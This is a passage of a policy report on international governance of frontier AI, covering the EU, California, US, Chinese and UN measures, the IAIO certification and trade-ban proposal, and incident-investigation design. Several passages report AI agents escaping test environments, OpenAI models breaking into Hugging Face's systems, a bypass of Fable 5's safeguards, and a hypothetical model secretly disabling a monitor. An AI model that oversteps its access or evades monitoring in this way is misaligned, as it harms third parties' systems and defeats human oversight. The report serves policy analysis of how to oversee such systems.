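| China | Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, orders to correct faults and suspension of the service |

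The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and examine the model, with outside experts if it wants. It can also order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU. It can fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

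The Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Biometric Update notes that the incidents behind much of this year's concern happened during testing. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to assess risks during development too, but the code is voluntary.

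California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can enforce those commitments, though each company still decides most of what it commits to. Developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The lead sponsors of three state laws described the behaviour of recent AI agents as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court.

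The United States has no comparable law, but it has used export controls forcefully. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The government first allowed one of them back for about a hundred American institutions, according to Accascina. Fortune (2026) reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These decisions show that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, but they were made under few published rules, so another country could not easily copy the method or predict the next decision.

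Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Trump called their commitments "morally binding". On 4 October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The task force has already said that reporting security incidents is mandatory, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it has not specified how it will monitor companies or what penalties they could face.

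China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessments cover politically forbidden content as well as safety. A government-backed framework published in 2025 discusses loss of human control, but companies do not have to follow it.

### The missing check on regulators

No international programme examines any of these regulators. No outside body assesses whether the Commission has enough engineers to evaluate a frontier model, whether California's attorney general investigates the incidents that companies report, or whether China's assessors test for dangerous abilities as carefully as they test for forbidden speech. Domestic courts and legislatures can question the regulators, but foreign governments have no audit of them to read. The national institutes test models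 but do not assess one another's regulators.

Auditing AI regulators would first require a shared standard. ICAO's auditors can check whether a state's rules conform to the annexes. The AI laws in the EU, California and China today have different purposes, and an auditor would have no agreed basis for finding fault with any of them. Some researchers have proposed jurisdictional certification, which would certify a country's whole regulatory system, but no government or international body offers it.

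The fifth step is therefore missing for states as well. A country that lets its developers take risks with other people's computer systems doesn't lose a vote or a rating, and its companies keep their foreign customers unless another government acts on its own.

### What the UN bodies can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI.

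The panel published its first assessment in July 2026 and a brief on the loss of human control in September. It can give a government without AI experts an analysis of the evidence that does not come from a company or a rival state. But it cannot enter a laboratory, demand a company's test results or tell governments which policy to adopt. When the brief came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier labs and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). He can only encourage them, so the panel may learn little about the companies that have the most to hide.

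The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in May 2027. It includes every UN member, which gives developing countries a hearing they lack in talks between the US, the EU and China. But it cannot adopt binding rules, and Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the AI for Good summit in Geneva that agreement among so many governments was "almost impossible". Developing countries also see the risks differently from the few countries that lead the technology. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg interviewed Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation about the reasons.

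The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Council heard from AI company executives on 23 September 2026. In the IPS Journal article *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff complains that many members were anxious not to intrude on other UN agencies.

### The calls for an international body

In the best-known early proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment. The proposal combined the IAEA's safeguards inspections with powers over safety that the agency has never had.

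The calls multiplied in 2026, and several cite incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems.

In June, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies then urged the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

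Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September that developers should slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. At the Security Council, he proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). He also wanted systems that would let governments assess frontier models for themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported slowing down, as did Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help work out the details. In early 2025 Hassabis had suggested an international research centre like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and a monitoring body like the IAEA. Companies that lead the market have an interest in supporting such rules,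 since they could gain from restraints on their competitors. Their support still removes the usual objection that industry considers the rules unworkable.

The most prominent proposal from governments came on 21 September, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three demands:

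1. Companies should publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

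The 22 signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews, but the leaders asked governments only to "explore" it, and did not specify who would inspect what or set thresholds.

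Not every country missing from the list is opposed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards and plans to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency. France has its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November. President Emmanuel Macron argued that accepting its principles should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

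Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested on 17 September that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to the one for civil aviation (The Straits Times, *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*). Nine days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, in which states would agree on general principles and institutions first and negotiate specific duties later (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it too late to ask for a pause. Alan Tan, an aviation law professor in Singapore, also favours a body like ICAO, but he argues that governments do not agree on how much priority to give AI safety, whereas nobody disputes that aircraft must be rigorously safe.

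On 13 October, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including the influential AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a narrower and more concrete plan. It called for companies to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. An international body would set standards for safely giving such models more access. Companies would have to report containment failures to a register, which the body would keep and which would eventually become public. This is closer to aviation's accident reporting than to nuclear inspections, and would be easier to start because the new body would not have to judge whether a whole model was safe.

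Guterres took up the subject again at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, where he asked governments to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He leaves office at the end of December. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI on 15 December. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026 (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). Governments have not agreed on any, with less than a month to go.

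### The case against a new body

The US administration objects on grounds of sovereignty and competition. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump argues that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that there is no "magical kill switch" and that rivals would carry on if America stopped.

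That is a good argument against slowing down unilaterally, but a weaker one against a standard that would also bind China, if the two governments could verify each other's compliance. Nobody has yet shown that they could. China has also criticised the proposed slowdown, warning against "fearmongering" and objecting to Amodei's wish to hold back China's progress. But it does not oppose international institutions in general, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly headquartered in Shanghai.

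Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He thinks the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential threat, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree with him about the cause. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's view does not rule out their proposal, since aviation normally responds to engineering failures with common standards and incident reports. His objection is stronger against plans that depend on AI being an existential danger.

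Others believe existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters in October that the AI Act can deal with the risk from rogue AI systems, although the Commission's president had signed the Finnish-Norwegian statement less than three weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible if the Act protects Europe and a new institution would protect everyone else, but Virkkunen seems overconfident given the Act's exclusion for testing. The American task force plans to rely on existing criminal and civil law, working with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that lawyers have doubts about this approach because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Federico Fusco, a legal scholar cited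 by Biometric Update, says that releasing a capable model can increase the danger before anyone has committed an offence. He recommends confidential notice to a regulator and a risk assessment before release, without a full licensing system.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also wants governments to use the laws they have, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks companies, not machines, are out of control and would carry on undisturbed during years of treaty negotiations. He would rather see prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

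The former OECD official replies that governments can act quickly when they want to. They founded the International Energy Agency soon after the 1973 oil shock, and set up the Financial Action Task Force without waiting for a universal treaty. Both examples are fair, but the United States helped found both bodies. An AI body set up by the countries that signed in September would start without either of the governments that oversee most frontier developers.

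## Proposals to certify national AI regulators and restrict market access

A new AI body without the United States or China would need a way to influence countries outside it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using trade. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose regulators meet a common minimum standard, and certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft.

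### How the organisation would work

The plan covers civilian AI, which leaves out systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It has five parts.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, starting with risks to public safety, and the IAIO turns them into requirements for national regulators.
2. The IAIO examines each country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them, then certifies the country as a whole. National regulators still inspect the firms.
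3. Certified countries ban imports if AI from an uncertified country went into them anywhere along the supply chain.
4. Certified countries can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.
5. After a transition period, the IAIO can make these bans a condition of certification, so that a country has to enforce them to be certified itself.

As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to describe the model to their regulator before training it. Large AI firms and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and these data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

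Certifying countries instead of firms is partly meant to protect secrets. An inspector who examines a developer closely enough to judge its safety may learn how it trains its models, and few governments would let a rival's citizens learn that. Under the plan, the developer shows its methods only to its own country's regulator. The drawback is that certifying a regulator reveals little about any particular model, just as ICAO's audits reveal little about any particular aircraft design.

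Developers' secret algorithms could still matter to the people who write the standards. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so a fixed threshold for computing power gradually misses dangerous models. Trager and colleagues reply that regulators could estimate this progress from a model's test scores and the computing power used to train it, without seeing the algorithms.

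A country with few specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, and would only have to impose the penalties.

The plan borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force. To support these models, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a huge increase in passengers. That is weak evidence for ICAO's effect, because aircraft also improved enormously. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues offers better support, finding that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

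### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Punishing a country that breaks an agreement creates a free-rider problem. Suppose ten certified countries buy AI services from a country that has just lost its certificate. Banning these imports would cost each buyer $1 billion a year. If most of them imposed a ban, the seller would reform, and the extra safety would be worth $3 billion a year to each of the ten. But each buyer would do best if the other nine imposed the ban while it went on importing, and if they all reason this way, none of them will impose it.

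Under the IAIO rule, however, a buyer that keeps importing loses its own certificate, and the other nine must then stop buying its AI products. If those sales are worth $2 billion a year to the buyer, it loses less by spending $1 billion to enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues argue that this makes enforcement the default, because governments that want to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules.

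But someone still has to withdraw the certificate. If all ten buyers depend heavily on the seller, their representatives can agree to leave it certified, much as the Financial Action Task Force has never grey-listed a G7 country. The rule stops one country from quietly opting out of a ban that the others want, but it does much less when no country wants the ban.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter rule would be harder to agree on, and that if a key country left, others could follow. Each departure would make the certified market smaller, so the remaining members would have less to lose by leaving. They think the agreement might then fall back to a version without compulsory enforcement, if it survived at all.

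### An example with three countries

The effect of a threat to restrict market access depends heavily on which country makes it and which country it targets, as three invented countries illustrate. Arden hosts a frontier developer with sales of $50 billion a year, of which $30 billion come from Arden, $15 billion from Belmar and $5 billion from elsewhere. The developer's profit is 40% of sales. Belmar is a large market with no frontier developer. Corva is a small state that wants to attract one.

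Suppose first that Belmar is certified and Arden is not, and that meeting the IAIO's standards would cost the developer $2 billion a year. A ban on its models in Belmar would cost the developer $6 billion in profit, three times as much, so it should press Arden's government to seek certification.

But Belmar's businesses would have to switch to certified models worth, say, $12 billion a year less to them. Arden's government knows this and may not believe the threat. It could also cut Belmar off first, and each side would lose the same amount as if Belmar had acted, because the same trade would stop. If a certified competitor improved until switching cost Belmar only $1 billion a year, the threat would become much more believable.

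Suppose that Arden is certified too, and Corva invites the developer to move there and avoid the standards. Moving would save the developer $2 billion a year. But if Arden and Belmar both banned its products, it would lose $45 billion in sales and $18 billion in profit, so it would have no reason to move.

| Country | What it can threaten | What it loses if the threat is carried out |
|---|---|---|
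| Arden, the host | To cut off Belmar's access to the best models | $6 billion a year in its developer's profit |
| Belmar, the importer | To ban models from Arden | $12 billion a year in value to its businesses |
| Corva, the small state | To shelter a developer from the standards | The $200 million a year it hoped to collect in tax, and perhaps access to chips |

Restricting market access would therefore put strong pressure on Corva, but its effect on Arden is doubtful. It could stop developers from relocating to a haven, provided the countries with the main developers and markets had already joined.

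A partial move is harder to stop. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a developer could train in Arden and serve customers from data centres in Corva. Trager and colleagues describe the import rule in more than one way. A rule based only on where the developer trained the model would allow this arrangement, but a rule requiring every country in the supply chain to be certified would prohibit it.

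### The American interventions of 2026

The United States, the real country most like Arden, cut off foreign access twice in 2026, with no international standard behind either decision.

The US government's order of 12 June covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

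Anthropic believed that a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. It argued that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this second letter exempted no one from the controls on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the restrictions again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

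The decision was quick partly because few people had to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Even a foreign government that knew about the order would have had little opportunity to object beforehand.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. He pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

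The second intervention was the September policy of withholding new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Politico traced the policy to the White House's cyber office later that month, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

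This was apparently a request, not a legal order like the one in June. It is unclear whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision, as LBC reported, because the launch came more than three weeks before the request became public. A US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model", which would fit an earlier request. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the policy cannot have kept every model from the British.

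Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies had not responded to questions when *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) appeared that day, so the public confirmation came from the British side.

In both episodes, a country that buys American AI had little to threaten in return. Britain lobbied and regained access. Banning Anthropic's models in protest would have hurt British companies much as losing access did in June. But neither restriction lasted long. The June order also cut off American customers, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly, although Lutnick credited progress in talks with Anthropic.

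### The EU market and foreign revenue

Importers have more influence if developers need their money. The June order interrupted a product that Anthropic had supplied to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic was also announcing deals abroad, including one to provide its Claude models to 50,000 employees of the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services in 56 countries.

The EU's privacy law is the main precedent for using a large market in this way. According to Trager and colleagues, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep their access to Europe, and the law affected company policies or national regulation in at least 120 countries. The EU could do something similar with the AI Act, which already lets the European Commission order a dangerous model off the market.

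Still, the precedent is less helpful if the US government objects. The United States did not forbid Apple to protect Europeans' privacy, but it has asked developers to keep unreleased models from a foreign evaluator. If the EU made such an evaluation a condition of sale, a developer could not satisfy both governments and would probably obey the United States, which can shut down its operations at home.

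A ban may also cost a developer less than its European sales suggest. If the developer has too few chips to serve all its customers, it can sell the computing capacity freed by the ban to someone else. The loss grows when the chip shortage ends or when other large markets join the ban. In the example, the developer loses $6 billion in profit if Belmar acts alone and $8 billion if every other foreign market joins. The strongest argument for an international certificate is therefore that it could give many importers a common reason to act at the same time.

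Trager and colleagues also give host countries reasons to join that don't depend on threats. Those countries' firms would face one set of rules abroad, and the IAIO could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A serious AI accident anywhere could also turn the public against the whole industry. These are real benefits, but the Trump administration evidently thinks it can get enough of them without a global regulator. In September Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

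### Tracing AI and controlling remote access

One version of the import rule covers any AI involved in developing a product, which could include software that suppliers used years earlier. Customs officers couldn't enforce this by inspecting goods, because a car's door hinge would look the same whether or not an engineer used an uncertified model to design it.

Even careful manufacturers would struggle to comply with a ban on products made using uncertified AI. If a car contains parts from 200 suppliers, and each has an independent 1% chance of having used uncertified AI, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A strict ban would then exclude most cars, while a ban that relied on suppliers' own declarations would be easy to evade.

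Trager and colleagues compare tracing AI's role in products to tracing certified timber, which auditors follow from the forest to the shop because nobody can identify it by looking. They add that developers can mark digital files to show where they came from, and that regulators could trust one another's checks instead of tracing every component. Marking could work for an AI-generated video but not for a metal hinge designed with AI, because the mark on the design file would not carry over to the metal. A ban on uncertified models and AI services would be far easier to enforce than a ban on every product they had influenced.

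Services bring a different problem because a customer in Belmar can use a model in Corva without anything physical crossing a border. Belmar could stop its banks and large companies from buying access, because they sign contracts and keep records. Stopping individuals who disguise their location would be much harder. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

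Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how the June order extended laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to the use of a model. The order raised questions about whether the government has that power. Anthropic's blanket shutdown also showed that the company could not reliably identify foreign users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make selective bans easier but reduce privacy. They would not stop people from running copied model weights, which they can do without the developer's help.

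### Whether trade law allows the bans

Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules probably permit these restrictions. The agreements on goods and services let governments take measures necessary to protect life or health, provided the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. Separate exceptions cover essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours international standards, so a ban based on an IAIO standard should be easier to defend than a ban based on one country's own rule.

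A ban may have to pass a necessity test. A WTO panel would consider the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the importance of public safety to count heavily in the ban's favour, and they think the ban would probably pass if it reduced the risks.

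That condition is hard to meet. If customers can easily reach banned models online, the ban contributes less to safety. A developer with an excellent record in an uncertified country could also propose direct testing of its model as an alternative. The importing government would have to show why testing was not enough, perhaps because tests can miss dangers that good supervision during training would catch.

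Banning a safe door hinge because of the software behind it would be harder to defend. WTO safety exceptions usually apply to the final product, so the ban would rely heavily on the argument that they also cover how it was made. Trager and colleagues say only that they "arguably" can. The security exceptions also have limits. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could review a government's claim to be acting in an international emergency.

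Existing trade agreements may also not cover AI. Even if they do, a ruling might not settle a dispute, because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The greater danger for an importing country may be retaliation, which trading partners can impose without waiting for a WTO panel to rule.

### Later designs

President Macron's more recent proposal to make the principles of the Paris Call a condition of market access could apply directly to companies rather than to their national regulators. A careful developer would then keep its foreign customers even if its government ran a poor regulator. But that government would be under less pressure to improve it, as happens when the EU exempts a good airline from a country-wide ban.

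*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and of their developers' security and management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. It could therefore act on dangerous models before anyone sold them, which an import ban cannot do. But Britain's experience in September suggests that the institutes would need a legal right to examine models, because a host government can persuade its developers to withdraw voluntary access.

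Lennart Heim, who worked on the IAIO proposal, also co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes six ways to check compliance without relying entirely on the host country's regulator, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If these worked, importers would have better evidence for deciding whether a country deserved its certificate. Much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing.

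## Which features would transfer to frontier AI and which would not

Microsoft concluded from its case studies that AI policymakers should ask which functions they need instead of choosing one institution to copy. Comparing the older regimes function by function is more precise, although some features, such as audits, require a common standard first.

### Technical annexes that change without a new treaty

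ICAO's Council can change a technical annex by vote, without a new treaty, and the Chicago delegates kept the dispute over routes and fares separate from the technical rules. Regroup Playbook suggests a similar split for AI, with common safety rules set in one forum and disputes over export controls and computing power handled through bilateral deals and smaller coalitions.

An AI convention could require each state to make its developers test for severe risks, and an annex could list the tests. If researchers discovered a new kind of attack, a council could add a test without waiting for parliaments to approve it. The framework convention that Singapore proposed in September would suit this design.

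Technical details in AI often contain political choices, which a council of experts could not settle by a vote. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* One expert mentioned the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for discrimination. Under this rule, a hiring system that selects 50% of the men who apply should select at least 40% of the women. The expert said a standard built on the rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

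The annex system transfers well to other subjects where governments' aims are closer, such as protecting models from theft or keeping records of what an AI agent did.

### Notified differences

ICAO's system of notified differences, in which countries report where their rules depart from its standards, requires a common text, and AI does not have one. But AI laws already differ from one another in ways that outsiders could easily miss.

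*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions of an AI incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model secretly disabled a monitoring program during routine work and an engineer noticed before anyone was hurt, the developer might have to report it in California but not in the EU. A regulator elsewhere who compared the two sets of incident figures could wrongly conclude that Californian models were more dangerous.

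Notified differences should transfer almost unchanged once there is a common text. With a public list of these differences, governments would know more about each other than they do now, without needing inspectors or exposing any developer's secrets. A government could still abuse the system by accepting a standard and then declaring a difference on every demanding provision. It could also fail to notice its own differences, as many of ICAO's members do.

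### An oversight audit for AI regulators

As with jurisdictional certification, auditors could examine an AI regulator without learning how developers train their models.

The regulator's files could still contain secrets, which would make peer review between rival countries difficult. Hatz summarises Ding's historical study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China might find it easier to accept auditors from third countries than from each other.

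Suppose such a team visits Arden, the invented country that hosts a frontier developer, and asks five questions based on ICAO's critical elements.

| Question | Evidence | Result in Arden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the law let the regulator examine models that a developer uses only internally? | The law, and a case in which the regulator used this power | Satisfactory |
| 2. Can the regulator's own staff repeat a developer's tests for dangerous abilities? | Staff records and a recent test report | Not satisfactory |
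| 3. Must developers report serious incidents and near misses by a deadline? | The rule and the log of reports | Satisfactory |
| 4. Has the regulator inspected every frontier developer on site in the past year? | Inspection records | Satisfactory |
| 5. Does the regulator verify that developers have fixed serious faults? | A sample of closed cases | Not satisfactory |

Arden scores 60% (3 ÷ 5) by ICAO's method. Other governments would learn from the audit that Arden's regulator relies on developers' own test results and closes cases without checking the repairs.

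The score itself would be less useful, because a second country that failed only question 1 would score 80% even though its regulator could not look at internal models. ICAO's practice of flagging urgent failures separately would therefore be essential.

Even a perfect score would not show that any particular model was safe, or that the developer's tests looked for the right dangers. Auditors could also misjudge how well a regulator resists political pressure, as IAEA reviewers did in Japan in 2007. To help assess the skill of the regulator's staff, auditors could give them a model with a hidden flaw and see whether they found it.

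Audits would also have to be more frequent than in aviation, where a country would go almost ten years between visits at ICAO's 2025 pace. Few countries host frontier developers, so a small team could visit each of those countries every year.

Other countries may need help more than scrutiny. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, lists countries' unequal capacity to govern AI as an obstacle to cooperation. Oversight audits would transfer with these changes if membership required them. If reviews happened only at a government's invitation, as in nuclear safety, the weakest regulators might never be reviewed.

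### Investigation without blame

Regroup Playbook points out that aviation's no-blame investigations still leave regulators free to punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. A shared vocabulary makes reports from different countries comparable.

AI has many incidents but few of these arrangements. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing databases contain only incidents that the press reported or someone volunteered. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies therefore still need employees and customers who are willing to report problems.

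The closest equivalent to an air crash investigation followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Staff from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. The investigators also had no legal power to demand more access.

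Protection from blame is easier to justify for a mechanic than for one of the world's most valuable companies. A workable rule could protect employees' statements and near-miss reports that are made promptly, while leaving the company liable for any damage and for concealing evidence. The health regulations let other countries punish the country that reports an outbreak first, and a rule for AI should avoid that mistake.

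AI incidents will be harder to classify than aircraft crashes because AI harms often cross categories, as when a cyberattack also disables the safety procedures of a biology laboratory. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) credits the IAEA with a standard vocabulary that lets people in different organisations interpret a nuclear incident quickly. For AI, investigators could start with a narrower scale that records only how far a system exceeded its permissions and how long it took someone to stop it. Incident classification would transfer if its scope were limited in this way and investigators had legal access to evidence.

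### Accepting another country's test results

An airworthiness certificate covers one identifiable aircraft. A test report on an AI model goes out of date sooner, because the developer may retrain the model or give it new tools. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that a certificate for a large language model might lose its value shortly after issue, and that it might be better to certify the organisation.

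Still, it would be wasteful for every country to repeat every test. If a full set of tests takes ten specialists four weeks, 20 countries testing separately would use 800 person-weeks, compared with 40 if they shared one result. Each additional team would also give more people access to an unreleased model, which increases the risk of theft.

When regulators rely on one another's approvals, one regulator's mistake can spread to all the others, as happened with the 737 MAX. Governments could reduce this danger by sharing the evidence from tests instead of relying on one country's decision. The testing country would give its partners a record of the exact model version, the tools used, the number of attempts and the raw results. Each partner could repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the tests before making its own decision about the risk. After any major change to the model, the record would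 no longer be valid.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that an international agreement could create shared certification authorities and mutual recognition that no country could build alone. On the terms above, mutual recognition of test results would transfer to frontier AI, but automatic acceptance of another country's approval would not, at least until regulators have much more experience of one another's work.

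### No equivalent of the capital ratio

AI researchers have many scores for what a model can do but no agreed measure of how safe it is. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

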